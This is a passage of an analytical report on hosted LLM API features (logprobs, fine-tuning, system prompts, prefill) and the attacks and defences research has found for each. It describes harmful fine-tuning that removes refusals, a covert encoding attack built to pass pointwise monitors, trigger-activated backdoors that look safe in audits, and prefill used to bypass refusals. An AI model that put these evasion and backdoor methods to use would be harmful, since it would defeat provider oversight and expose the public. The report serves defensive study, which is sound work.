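### Watching for changes with a single token

A later method avoids this conflict because it needs only the few logprobs that some interfaces return on request, not logit bias. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a one-letter prompt at regular intervals, ask for one token in reply, and record the logprobs of that token and the most likely alternatives. These logprobs should shift if the provider has changed the model.

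They can't simply check whether the numbers are identical, because logprobs vary slightly even when nothing has changed. The provider's computers process many customers' requests together, and the mix affects the arithmetic, as does the hardware that happens to handle a request. The researchers therefore compare averages. Let $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ be the average logprob of token $i$ over $N$ requests in one period, and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ its average over $N$ requests in another. If $n$ different tokens appear in the results, the test statistic is

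$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)} \right|$$

This is the average distance that a token's logprob has moved. (If a token is missing from one reply because it fell outside the top few, they fill the gap with the lowest logprob in that reply.)

They use a permutation test to judge whether $S$ is too large to be chance. They pool all $2N$ results, shuffle them into two random groups of $N$, and recalculate $S$. They repeat this many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give an $S$ at least as large as the original. If the model hasn't changed, the original grouping is like any random one, so many shuffles will match it.

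Suppose there is only one token, with logprobs of −0.98, −1.00 and −1.02 before a certain date and −1.18, −1.20 and −1.22 after it. The averages are −1.00 and −1.20, so $S = 0.20$. There are 20 ways to split six numbers into a first and a second group of three, and only the actual split and the same split with the groups swapped give a gap that large. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, which is weak evidence. With ten equally well-separated results on each side, there would be 184,756 splits and the p-value would be about 0.00001.

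To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues took five open models and made 58 altered versions of each by training it a little further, deleting some of its weights or adding noise. They compared their method with two others: one measures changes in accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other, Model Equality Testing, compares the wording of replies to 25 prompts. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that a comparison involving an altered model gives a larger statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1.

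| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of one sample an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The difference in cost is very large, but logprob tracking's lead in accuracy over the algebra questions is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.864 to 0.958 against 0.802 to 0.944). Logprob tracking seems much better at detecting tiny changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, compared with about 6% for the algebra questions and half for Model Equality Testing. It could also often detect a single step of further training, although all three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning. The five models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results are less informative about very large models.

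The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses that each serve a particular model) from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They could not know when a change had actually occurred, so they set a strict threshold, flagging a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and one was on xAI's 14.

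Of the four providers asked about some of the earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. So the 37 cases remain suspicions, and some may be harmless. In one, the text of the tokens changed but the probabilities stayed the same, which looks like a superficial change to how the software splits text into tokens. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or a new hidden prompt.

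Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download. Open models probably made up most of the sample, since OpenAI, xAI and Azure accounted for only about a fifth of the endpoints. The changes may still surprise customers who picked an open model expecting it to stay the same.

A provider that wanted to hide its changes could try to recognise the monitoring requests and answer them with the old model. It could also refuse requests for very short outputs. In September 2025, customers who reached GPT-4.1 through the gateway OpenRouter suddenly had to ask for at least 16 tokens, though OpenAI's own interface still allowed one.

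### Checking whether a provider serves the model it advertises

Tracking can show that a model has changed, but not whether it was the right model to begin with. A provider might charge for a large model and secretly serve a smaller one, or a "quantized" copy that saves memory by storing each weight less precisely. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways for customers to catch this.

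Methods that used only the output text did badly. Classifiers trained to tell a model's writing from its quantized copy's were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Standard benchmarks didn't help much either. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.17% and its quantized copy 77.84%. Model Equality Testing had some success with larger models, but a provider could defeat it by mixing the real model's replies with the substitute's.

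Cai and colleagues found logprobs to be the strongest software-only check. An auditor runs a trusted copy of the advertised model and compares its logprobs with the provider's. However, even the same model gives slightly different logprobs on different hardware. The check also doesn't work for models such as GPT-4.1, whose weights are secret, because the auditor can't get a copy. Customers of those models can watch for changes but can't verify that the provider was serving the advertised model to begin with.

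The researchers also note that a provider can end the inspection by no longer returning logprobs. They see more promise in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that let a customer verify which model is running. In their test with an 8-billion-parameter model, this reduced throughput by 15% for a single request but by less than 3% for 64 simultaneous ones. Such an environment would reveal nothing about the model's width, but it works only if the provider agrees to install it.

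### Which models still return logprobs

Chauvin and colleagues requested logprobs from 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter in 2025 and got them from 164, or 23%. The 164 included all the available xAI models, several from OpenAI, and many open models.

OpenAI and xAI have since withdrawn logprobs from some of their newer models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprob settings from any request with reasoning switched on, where the model works through the problem before it answers. Developers can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither returns logprobs. They can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that these models can still return logprobs. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2, released in November, doesn't mention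 them.

Support may be less consistent than the documentation suggests. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that a request for logprobs worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4 mini, even with reasoning switched off.

xAI's *Chat Completions*, its reference page for developers, lists logprobs as unsupported on Grok 4.20 and all newer models. If a program asks for them, the interface silently ignores the request. Older Grok models can still return up to eight per token. The page also lists logit bias as unsupported.

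The evidence on Google and Anthropic is older. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 Google's Vertex AI platform returned the top five logprobs and Anthropic returned none. Google's support also depended on the interface. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin got an error when requesting logprobs from Gemini 2.0 Flash through an OpenAI-compatible interface, and a reply on Google's forum confirmed that the interface did not support them. Neither source shows what the current Gemini and Claude models return.

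OpenAI and xAI don't give security as the reason for these withdrawals. OpenAI's restriction applies when a model uses reasoning, so it may have more to do with how reasoning models work than with the attacks of 2024.

### Who benefits when logprobs disappear

Removing the top few logprobs lowers the provider's risk, though probably not by much. The known methods for extracting a model's width depended on logit bias, so a provider that has already restricted logit bias gains little more protection against them. Removing logprobs also gives competitors less information to use when they distil the provider's model. Developers with secret system prompts may benefit slightly too, because researchers have used logprobs to reconstruct hidden prompts.

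Without logprobs, customers face more risk because they lose the cheapest way to notice that a provider has changed the model. At GPT-4.1 prices, sampling 189 endpoints every hour would cost about $26 a year with logprobs, nearly $28,000 with Model Equality Testing and $63,000 with the algebra questions. DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day, shut down after 40 days because it was costing $5 a day.

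xAI instead directs customers to a "system fingerprint", a code in each reply that is meant to indicate changes to its systems. This is convenient, but customers have to trust xAI to update the code. An independent check is most useful when that trust fails, for instance if an intruder or a rogue employee has tampered with the model. (Unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt did reach users of X in 2025, though monitoring the developer interface might not have caught them.) The customers' own users are also exposed, because they may rely on a medical or legal application without knowing which model is behind it.

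Logprobs therefore enlarge the attack surface in the sense that they make more attacks possible, but withdrawing them may well increase expected harm once customers' losses are included. No one has measured both the harm from attacks and the losses to customers. The 2024 attacks yielded a number and one layer with no obvious use, and it is unclear whether the 37 suspected changes hurt anyone.

A provider could return the top few logprobs without offering logit bias, as xAI does on its older models. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover a model's full outputs without logit bias, and single-token tracking works without it. Carlini's team warned that other settings might leak the same information, so a provider would still need to test this configuration. Developers would lose a useful control over the model's wording but keep their confidence signal and the 14-cent alarm that single-token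 tracking provides.

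## Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, unlike token probabilities and logit bias. The customer uploads example conversations containing the replies they want, the provider trains a copy of its model on them, and the customer sends requests to the new copy. The customer never sees the weights and may have few settings to choose from. On OpenAI's service in 2023, the only setting was the number of passes through the data.

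Training adjusts the weights to make the uploaded replies more likely. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the change to them. $s_i$, $u_i$ and $a_i$ are the system prompt, user message and desired reply in example $i$. A reply with a 1% probability adds about 4.6 to the sum and one with a 90% probability adds about 0.1, so training concentrates on the replies that the model was least likely to give.

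The fine-tuning objective does not reward the model for behaving as before on requests outside the new examples. Fine-tuning also changes the same weights that the provider's safety training adjusted to make the model refuse harmful requests. If weakening those refusals helps the model fit the new examples, fine-tuning will weaken them.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by changing its weights, while a jailbreak prompt leaves the weights fixed and has to get past the refusals every time. Qi and colleagues showed the difference using a system prompt that told GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey every instruction. With the prompt alone, none of the model's replies to their harmful test requests received the worst safety rating. After they fine-tuned the model on ten examples, none of which contained harmful text, 87.3% of its replies received that rating with the same system prompt.

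Fine-tuning raises $p'_a$, the first section's notation for the chance that an old attack succeeds. The attack is old because anyone could already send the harmful requests to the original model, which would usually refuse them.

### What a few examples did in 2023

Qi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's customer interface and the open model Llama 2 on their own computers. They wrote 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use the companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies that scored 5, before and after fine-tuning.

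| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca, a harmless set of instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another harmless set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.)

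Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The harmless datasets did less damage, but those results may matter more to honest customers, who could weaken a model's safety training without noticing. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that turns a model into a tutor for high school students and assumes that the model's original safety training still works. The students would be the victims in that case, whereas a customer's deliberate attack puts the public at risk.

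The researchers suggest two reasons why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety. The model may forget some of its safety training as it learns something else, or training it to be helpful may work against training it to refuse.

They also mixed safety examples (harmful requests paired with refusals) into the training data. Adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones reduced the share of worst-rated replies from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Adding 1,000 to the Alpaca dataset reduced it only from 31.8% to 22.1%.

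OpenAI screened customers' training data at the time, but this stopped none of these jobs. A better filter was possible, because GPT-4 flagged all 100 openly harmful examples when the researchers asked it to judge them. However, it flagged none of the ten examples without harmful text. Screening also requires the provider to inspect customers' data, which may be private. Qi and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI before publishing.

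Fine-tuning on harmless data can also accidentally weaken safety training in models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now obsolete. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a harmless set of database queries through OpenAI's interface. The original model complied with none of their harmful test requests, and the tuned one complied with 12.4%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, likewise found that harmless examples weakened safety training. It also found that some attacks that edit a model's weights directly had lost much of their effect on newer open models, so old results don't always apply to newer models.

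### Why checking examples one at a time has limits

A provider can screen each training example before the job starts and each conversation with the tuned model afterwards. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, call these defences "pointwise" because they judge each item separately. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, their paper, argues that no pointwise defence can be enough, however accurately it judges each item.

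The argument depends on providers allowing some requests that contain harmful text, such as requests to translate or summarise it, because banning them would block legitimate work. It also depends on a model being able to answer most requests in several equally ordinary ways. If the attacker has given those variations a private meaning, the model can pass on forbidden information without writing anything objectionable.

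It is a bit like two people who have agreed that a lamp in a window means "come tonight". A police officer sees only a lamp, however carefully they look, because the message depends on the agreement. To have a chance of detecting it, the officer would need to compare many nights and notice a pattern.

Davies and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's interface using multiple-choice questions about dangerous or illegal activities. OpenAI's screening accepted the training data. With each of two versions of the attack, the tuned GPT-4o correctly answered 98.4% of 61 new questions from the more dangerous of two question sets. The researchers then added their own monitors, which flagged policy violations and anything suspicious. The two versions still scored 96.7% and 82.0%, while two attacks from 2024 that relied on visibly odd text dropped to 16.4% and 34.4%.

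The experiment doesn't establish how much harm such an attack could do. Choosing among listed answers is much easier than writing instructions, and the attacker had similar questions with known answers to train on. The models could also already provide the information, since the researchers had checked their answer key by jailbreaking several of them. Fine-tuning added a way to get the answers without alerting a monitor. Davies and colleagues don't consider this the most practical attack, and say it doesn't increase the risk in the short term.

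Their conclusion also applies only to pointwise defences. A provider could analyse many examples together, but a large dataset contains an enormous number of combinations of examples. The researchers also found ways to make this kind of analysis harder.

Testing a fine-tuned model can miss unsafe behavior. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond to a secret trigger. Without the trigger, the model gave the worst-rated reply to 4.2% of harmful requests, so it would have looked fairly safe in an audit. The figure rose to 63.3% when requests included the trigger.

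### TamperBench and the worst case

Developers can also try to make a model resistant to harmful fine-tuning before giving anyone else access to it. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test for such defences, because earlier papers had used different attacks and measures. It cites a review that found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

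One study tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against attack. It subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering. Eight were forms of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth altered the model's internal state while it ran. For every pairing of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result.

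StrongREJECT, a grading system, scored the replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific, convincing replies. The researchers counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When the search ignored MMLU-Pro, one 8-billion-parameter model looked very harmful, but its accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%, so its dangerous advice was probably not much use.

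Even with the rule, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, reached 0.86 and 0.93 in a smaller set of tests. Most of the hardened versions of Llama 3 did about as badly as the original. The best of them, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the unhardened model.

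This is a worst case for a hosted service, because TamperBench gives the attacker the weights and complete control over training, whereas a provider can reject data, choose the settings and filter the replies. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, which is probably closer to what a watchful provider would allow. After a search for its best settings, a hardening method called Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, every defence in this comparison left the score at 0.82 or higher.

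### Defences that use the provider's control over training

A provider can also defend the model while training it. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, first looked at what harmful fine-tuning does inside a model. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using only the model's internal state. These classifiers worked about equally well before and after the harmful fine-tuning, even though the tuned models complied with about 97% to 98% of harmful requests. The tuned models evidently still had the information needed to recognise a harmful request, but it no longer led them to refuse.

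Their defence, SafeHold, adds the terms that the standard training formula lacks:

$$L = L_{\text{customer}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{start}} + L_{\text{refusal}}$$

$L_{\text{customer}}$ is the usual penalty for failing to reproduce the customer's examples. The provider computes the other two terms from eight harmful requests of its own. $L_{\text{start}}$ grows if the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply drift from the original model's, and $L_{\text{refusal}}$ grows if the model becomes less likely to produce a complete refusal. The last term is included because a reply can open with a refusal and still become harmful. In one test, 22 of 32 replies that were at least 90% likely to open with a refusal went on to give harmful content.

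Tian and colleagues trained each of five open models on 300 harmful examples, then tested them with requests for malicious code. The average attack success rate was 95.08% without a defence and 23.05% with the SafeHold defence. The original models had a rate of 52.03%, so their safety training was evidently poor. The defended models also wrote correct code more often than the originals and rarely refused harmless requests.

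The results seem sensitive to the balance between the terms. Doubling the weight on $L_{\text{refusal}}$ raised the success rate on one model from 34.75% to 59.19%. All five models were small, and the harmful examples in the main test came from a standard dataset, not from an attacker trying to defeat SafeHold.

Another option is to repair the model after training. *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looks for the layer of the original model that most strengthens refusals and the layer that most weakens them. It trains a small add-on for those layers in the tuned model and switches it on only when a request resembles known harmful ones. In tests on a Llama 3.1 model with 0% to 20% harmful training data, the average share of unsafe replies fell from 11.54% to 0.08%, and accuracy on the customer's task stayed at about 92%.

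Zhang, He and colleagues use a simpler repair, training the damaged model a little more on a single well-chosen refusal. OpenAI's interface required at least ten examples, so they used ten for GPT-4.1, and its attack success rate fell from 12.4% back to 0%. When Zhang, Yuan and colleagues tried this repair on their own Llama 3.1 models, 4.14% of replies were still unsafe. The two teams used different data and graders, so the second result isn't a failed replication, but defences often do best in the papers that introduce them.

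None of these results addresses Davies and colleagues' argument. SafeHold and both repairs restore refusals of harmful requests, but in the attacks Davies and colleagues describe, the model receives a request it's allowed to answer, so there may be nothing to refuse. Li and colleagues found more generally that a defence applied at one stage (before, during or after training) rarely stops attacks from another stage, which suggests that a provider would need several defences.

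### What customers can protect by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also make a model safer, as measured when a customer repaired GPT-4.1 through the ordinary interface. However, the repair only undid damage from the customer's own earlier training. The original GPT-4.1 already had a success rate of 0%, so a customer who had never fine-tuned it would have been equally safe on this test.

The gains were clearer on models that started out weaker. The original Mistral 7B, an open model, complied with 23.6% of harmful requests. That rose to 34.5% after training on database queries and fell to 17.0% after the repair. The customer ended up with a model that was better at the task and safer than the one Mistral had released. Mistral could have made the same improvement for everyone with one more round of training.

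These tests measured whether models refused harmful requests. Resisting prompt injection is a different ability, and providers can train it themselves, as OpenAI does with its instruction hierarchy.

Fine-tuning can also protect models by producing safety classifiers. One version of the StrongREJECT grader is a small fine-tuned model, and Zhang, Yuan and colleagues judged replies with Llama Guard, which Meta made by fine-tuning one of its models. Neither required customers to have fine-tuning access to a closed model like GPT-4.1. A developer can build such a classifier on an open model and place it in front of any hosted one.

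Customer access to fine-tuning matters for outside testing. Qi et al., Davies et al. and Zhang et al. all found weaknesses in OpenAI's models through its fine-tuning interface. A provider could keep this benefit while offering fine-tuning only to vetted testers, much as Charnock et al. proposed for evaluators.

### OpenAI closes its service

In April 2024, OpenAI was still adding to its fine-tuning service, as it announced in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). A note added to that page on 8 May 2026 says that OpenAI is winding the service down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives the timetable:

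| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start. |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days can't start new jobs. |
| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers can't start new jobs. |

Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), OpenAI will remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions from the interface on 14 January 2027. If so, a customer who trains a copy of GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will have it for about eight days, unless they can arrange dedicated capacity with OpenAI.

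The timetable doesn't give a reason for the shutdown, but OpenAI gave one in an e-mail to developers. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company as writing that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer customers need fine-tuning. The quoted passage doesn't mention security. A customer on OpenAI's forum guessed that the company wanted to save money (*OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*).

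OpenAI had apparently stopped adding new models to the service well before it announced the closure. In another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer wrote that the only models left to tune were versions of GPT-4.1, plus o4-mini for training by reward instead of example replies. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini for retirement in October 2026.

Other companies continue to offer fine-tuning. Sawers reported that, as of May 2026, businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Users can also download Mistral's 7B model and fine-tune it without a hosted service.

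### Where the customers go

OpenAI expects prompting to replace most fine-tuning, sometimes with retrieval supplying private documents that customers might otherwise have trained on. Customers who switch avoid the risk from fine-tuning because the provider's safety training stays intact. Others may move to Google or Amazon, where a provider still controls the training.

The rest may train open models themselves. According to Sawers, Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes AI monitoring tools, told developers that a small group of firms was doing more training than ever on its own hardware, while everyone else was working on prompts and tools instead. Voss's remark is an impression, not a count, and doesn't show that OpenAI's decision caused anyone to switch. As with the e-mail connectors, the effect on total harm depends on how many customers move and how risky their new arrangement is.

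With an open model, no provider screens the training data, monitors the replies or can switch off a copy that turns out to be dangerous. Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless training made open models more willing to answer harmful requests. An honest developer who controls the training can address this with SafeHold or SLDR, both of which were tested on open models.

Attackers who tune open models themselves can leave the defences out, and they probably lose little from OpenAI's withdrawal of hosted fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025 and will be almost 21 months old when the last jobs end. Hossain and colleagues put the best open models only several months behind the best closed ones, so an attacker can probably download something stronger than GPT-4.1. The hosted service was more convenient, since it took only a small file and a few cents, but tuning a small open model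 doesn't require a data centre. Tian and colleagues ran all their experiments on one machine with four consumer graphics cards.

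## System prompts, prefilled replies and editable conversation history

Most developers customise a model through the text they send it rather than by training it. A hosted model keeps nothing between requests, so the developer's program usually resends the whole conversation each time, including the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. The program can change any of this text before sending it. It can put safety instructions at the top, write the opening words of the model's next reply, or insert earlier replies that the model never gave.

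Providers rely on system prompts for safety, but Anthropic has withdrawn prefilled replies from its newer models and limited what callers can change around the model's reasoning.

### Safety instructions on claude.ai

Some of the best evidence that an affordance can protect people comes from Anthropic's system cards, the test reports it publishes with its models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, with the same model called through the API without a system prompt. The site's system prompt contains safety instructions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, repeats the comparison.

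Anthropic sent the models harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 policy areas, and legitimate requests on the same sensitive subjects. It also had another Claude model play users who gradually steered longer conversations towards harm. Both tests ran without the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in production, such as real-time monitoring.

| | Opus 5, no system prompt | Opus 5, claude.ai | Fable 5.1, no system prompt | Fable 5.1, claude.ai |
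|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to harmful requests | 96.34% | 98.54% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Refusals of legitimate requests | 0.09% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Appropriate conduct in long conversations about suicide and self-harm | 69% | 90% | 60% | 94% |
| Appropriate conduct in long conversations about child safety | 86% | 99% | 84% | 100% |

The Fable 5.1 comparison better isolates the effect of the system prompt, because Fable 5.1 always reasons before it answers, which Anthropic calls thinking. The API results for Opus 5 mix tests with thinking on and off, while its claude.ai tests all had thinking on, so the system prompt may not explain the whole gap.

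With the system prompt, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful reply from Fable 5.1 fell from 5.33% to 0.47%. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the replies it marked as harmful discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail. For every 1,000 harmful and 1,000 legitimate requests, the system prompt would prevent about 49 harmful replies and cause three or four needless refusals. If legitimate requests on these subjects outnumber harmful ones by more than about 14 to 1, which seems likely, there would be more extra refusals than prevented harmful replies, though a needless refusal usually does much less damage than a harmful reply.

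These numbers can differ between cards even for the same model. The July card gives Fable 5, an earlier model, a harmless rate of 98.51% on claude.ai, and the September card gives it 99.54%. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates to its tests. This shift of about one percentage point is nearly half the 2.2-point gap for Opus 5, so comparisons within a card are more reliable than comparisons between cards.

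Anthropic also wrote the system prompt and the tests. Before launching Fable 5.1, it added instructions to correct faults its experts had found, such as the model's tendency to describe self-harm as a way of coping. That was sensible, but a prompt revised in response to particular tests may do better on them than on conversations nobody anticipated.

A system prompt is much quicker to change than a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports weaknesses in conversations about self-harm and child safety. Anthropic largely addressed them by updating the claude.ai system prompt and said it was working on a training fix for later models. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 60% on the long self-harm conversations without a system prompt, compared with 58% for Fable 5, with a margin of error of 14 points. So safe responses in these conversations still depended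 mostly on the system prompt nearly three months later.

The safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt only cover people who use claude.ai. Someone with an API account who wants harmful answers can leave the instructions out, and Anthropic then has to rely on its other safeguards. The system prompt probably helps most with users who aren't attackers, such as a person in distress whose conversation is going badly. Developers who build on the API have to write their own instructions, as Anthropic encourages them to do.

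### When the wording creates the weakness

A developer can also make a model less safe by wording the system prompt badly. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) had 11 models screen e-mail for phishing messages, which trick people into visiting malicious sites, and either block each e-mail or let it through. Each model judged 2,000 artificial e-mails, half of them phishing, under each of ten system prompts, for a total of 220,000 decisions.

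Six of the prompts ranged from very cautious to very permissive. The table gives averages across the 11 models.

| Emphasis of the system prompt | Phishing let through | Legitimate e-mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% |
| Trust based on context | 37% | 32% |
| Helpfulness | 40% | 36% |
| Minimal instructions | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

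On average, models let through far less phishing with the prompt stressing security than with minimal instructions, and more with the prompt stressing efficiency. Individual models varied much more than these averages. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of phishing with one prompt and 97% with another.

The 7% figure isn't much of an achievement, since a filter that blocked every message would let no phishing through. Litvak therefore tried a more specific prompt, which told the models to check whether the sender's address and the link used the same domain. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of phishing and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate e-mail.

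But an attacker can register a domain and use it for both the address and the link. The test set contained 73 such messages, and GPT-4o-mini caught 30.1% of them. Litvak read the longer explanations that models gave for letting these messages through, and 98% were consistent with the rule in the prompt, so the models were following a bad instruction. The rule also failed on ordinary office e-mail, such as a colleague's link to a document on another company's site. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of 100 legitimate messages of this kind.

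Litvak also reports that narrow instructions can hurt models that were already good at catching phishing. Claude Haiku 4.5's detection rate dropped from 94.6% to 75.4%. But with the six general prompts it had also blocked 81.2% of legitimate e-mail, so some of the detections it lost had come from blocking e-mail indiscriminately.

The wording of a system prompt can raise or lower the attack success rate, but it doesn't enlarge the attack surface in Manadhata and Wing's sense, because it adds no entry point, channel or stored data that an outsider can reach. Litvak writes that an organisation widens its attack surface by giving its e-mail agent a "helpful and efficient" persona, but the phishing arrives by e-mail whatever the prompt contains.

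The size of the effect may not carry over to current models. Litvak deliberately chose fast, cheap models and left out slower ones built for reasoning, and OpenAI is about to retire GPT-4o-mini. One more result suggests that the system prompt is the right place for such instructions, though. In a smaller experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, security wording in the system prompt raised the detection rate by 32 points on average, while similar wording in the user's message raised it by 0.9. (This experiment measured only how much phishing the model caught, so some of the gain may again have come from blocking more of everything.)

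### Leaks and unauthorised changes

A leaked system prompt can do real damage. If it reveals that an e-mail agent relies on matching domains, for example, an attacker knows what to imitate. Such leaks happened as early as February 2023, when a student named Kevin Liu got Microsoft's newly launched Bing chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions.

A good system prompt doesn't need to be secret. Anthropic began publishing the claude.ai system prompts in 2024, and the safety instructions still work. How much a developer loses in a leak depends on what the prompt contains. Passwords, trade secrets and rules that only work while attackers don't know about them lose their value, but an instruction to respond kindly to someone in distress works just as well after a leak.

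xAI's trouble with Grok came from inside the company. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed another unauthorised change to the prompt and said that it had violated company policy. The company then started publishing Grok's system prompts, added checks on employees' changes and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

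A few sentences in a system prompt can change a model's behaviour for a very large number of people. This helped Anthropic fix problems quickly, and it also made these changes at xAI possible. The changes harmed the public and xAI itself, but nobody attacked through the API, and closing the system prompt to outside developers would not have prevented either incident. xAI needed better control over its own employees' access. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders spot a strange instruction, although they still have to trust that the published version is the one in use.

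### Prefilled replies

With prefill, the caller writes the beginning of the reply and the model continues from there. For example, a program may need a list of keywords in a fixed format, but the model might begin with a friendly sentence that the program can't process. If the developer supplies the opening bracket of the list, the model will usually go straight on to the keywords. Developers have also used prefill to keep a model in character and to resume a reply that hit a length limit.

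Prefill is dangerous because a model continues from whatever text comes before, including words it didn't generate. When a model refuses a harmful request, it usually does so in its first few words, and prefill lets the caller write those words instead. The importance of these first words is also why the SafeHold defence for fine-tuning penalised changes to the first token of a reply.

Anthropic removed prefilling on 5 February 2026, when it launched Claude Opus 4.6. The *Claude Platform release notes* for that day state that the model "does not support prefilling assistant messages". Sonnet 4.6, released 12 days later, also rejected prefills, so programs that relied on them failed when developers switched models. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 also return an error, and developers should use system prompt instructions instead.

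Neither the release note nor the guide's entry on prefill gives a reason. Security is one plausible reason. Another is that models that think before they answer begin their output with reasoning, so it's less obvious where the caller's opening words should go. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a model that always thinks and also no longer lets the caller force a tool call. OpenAI's restrictions on logprobs likewise apply when a model is reasoning. However, Opus 4.6 could run without thinking, so this would be at most part of the explanation.

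Developers had a substitute for the most common use of prefills. Structured outputs, which hold a reply to a format the developer defines, were already in public beta on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*. They suit the keyword program well, but they aren't designed for resuming an interrupted reply or opening in a character's voice. A system prompt can ask for a particular opening, but the model may not comply, whereas a prefill set the opening directly.

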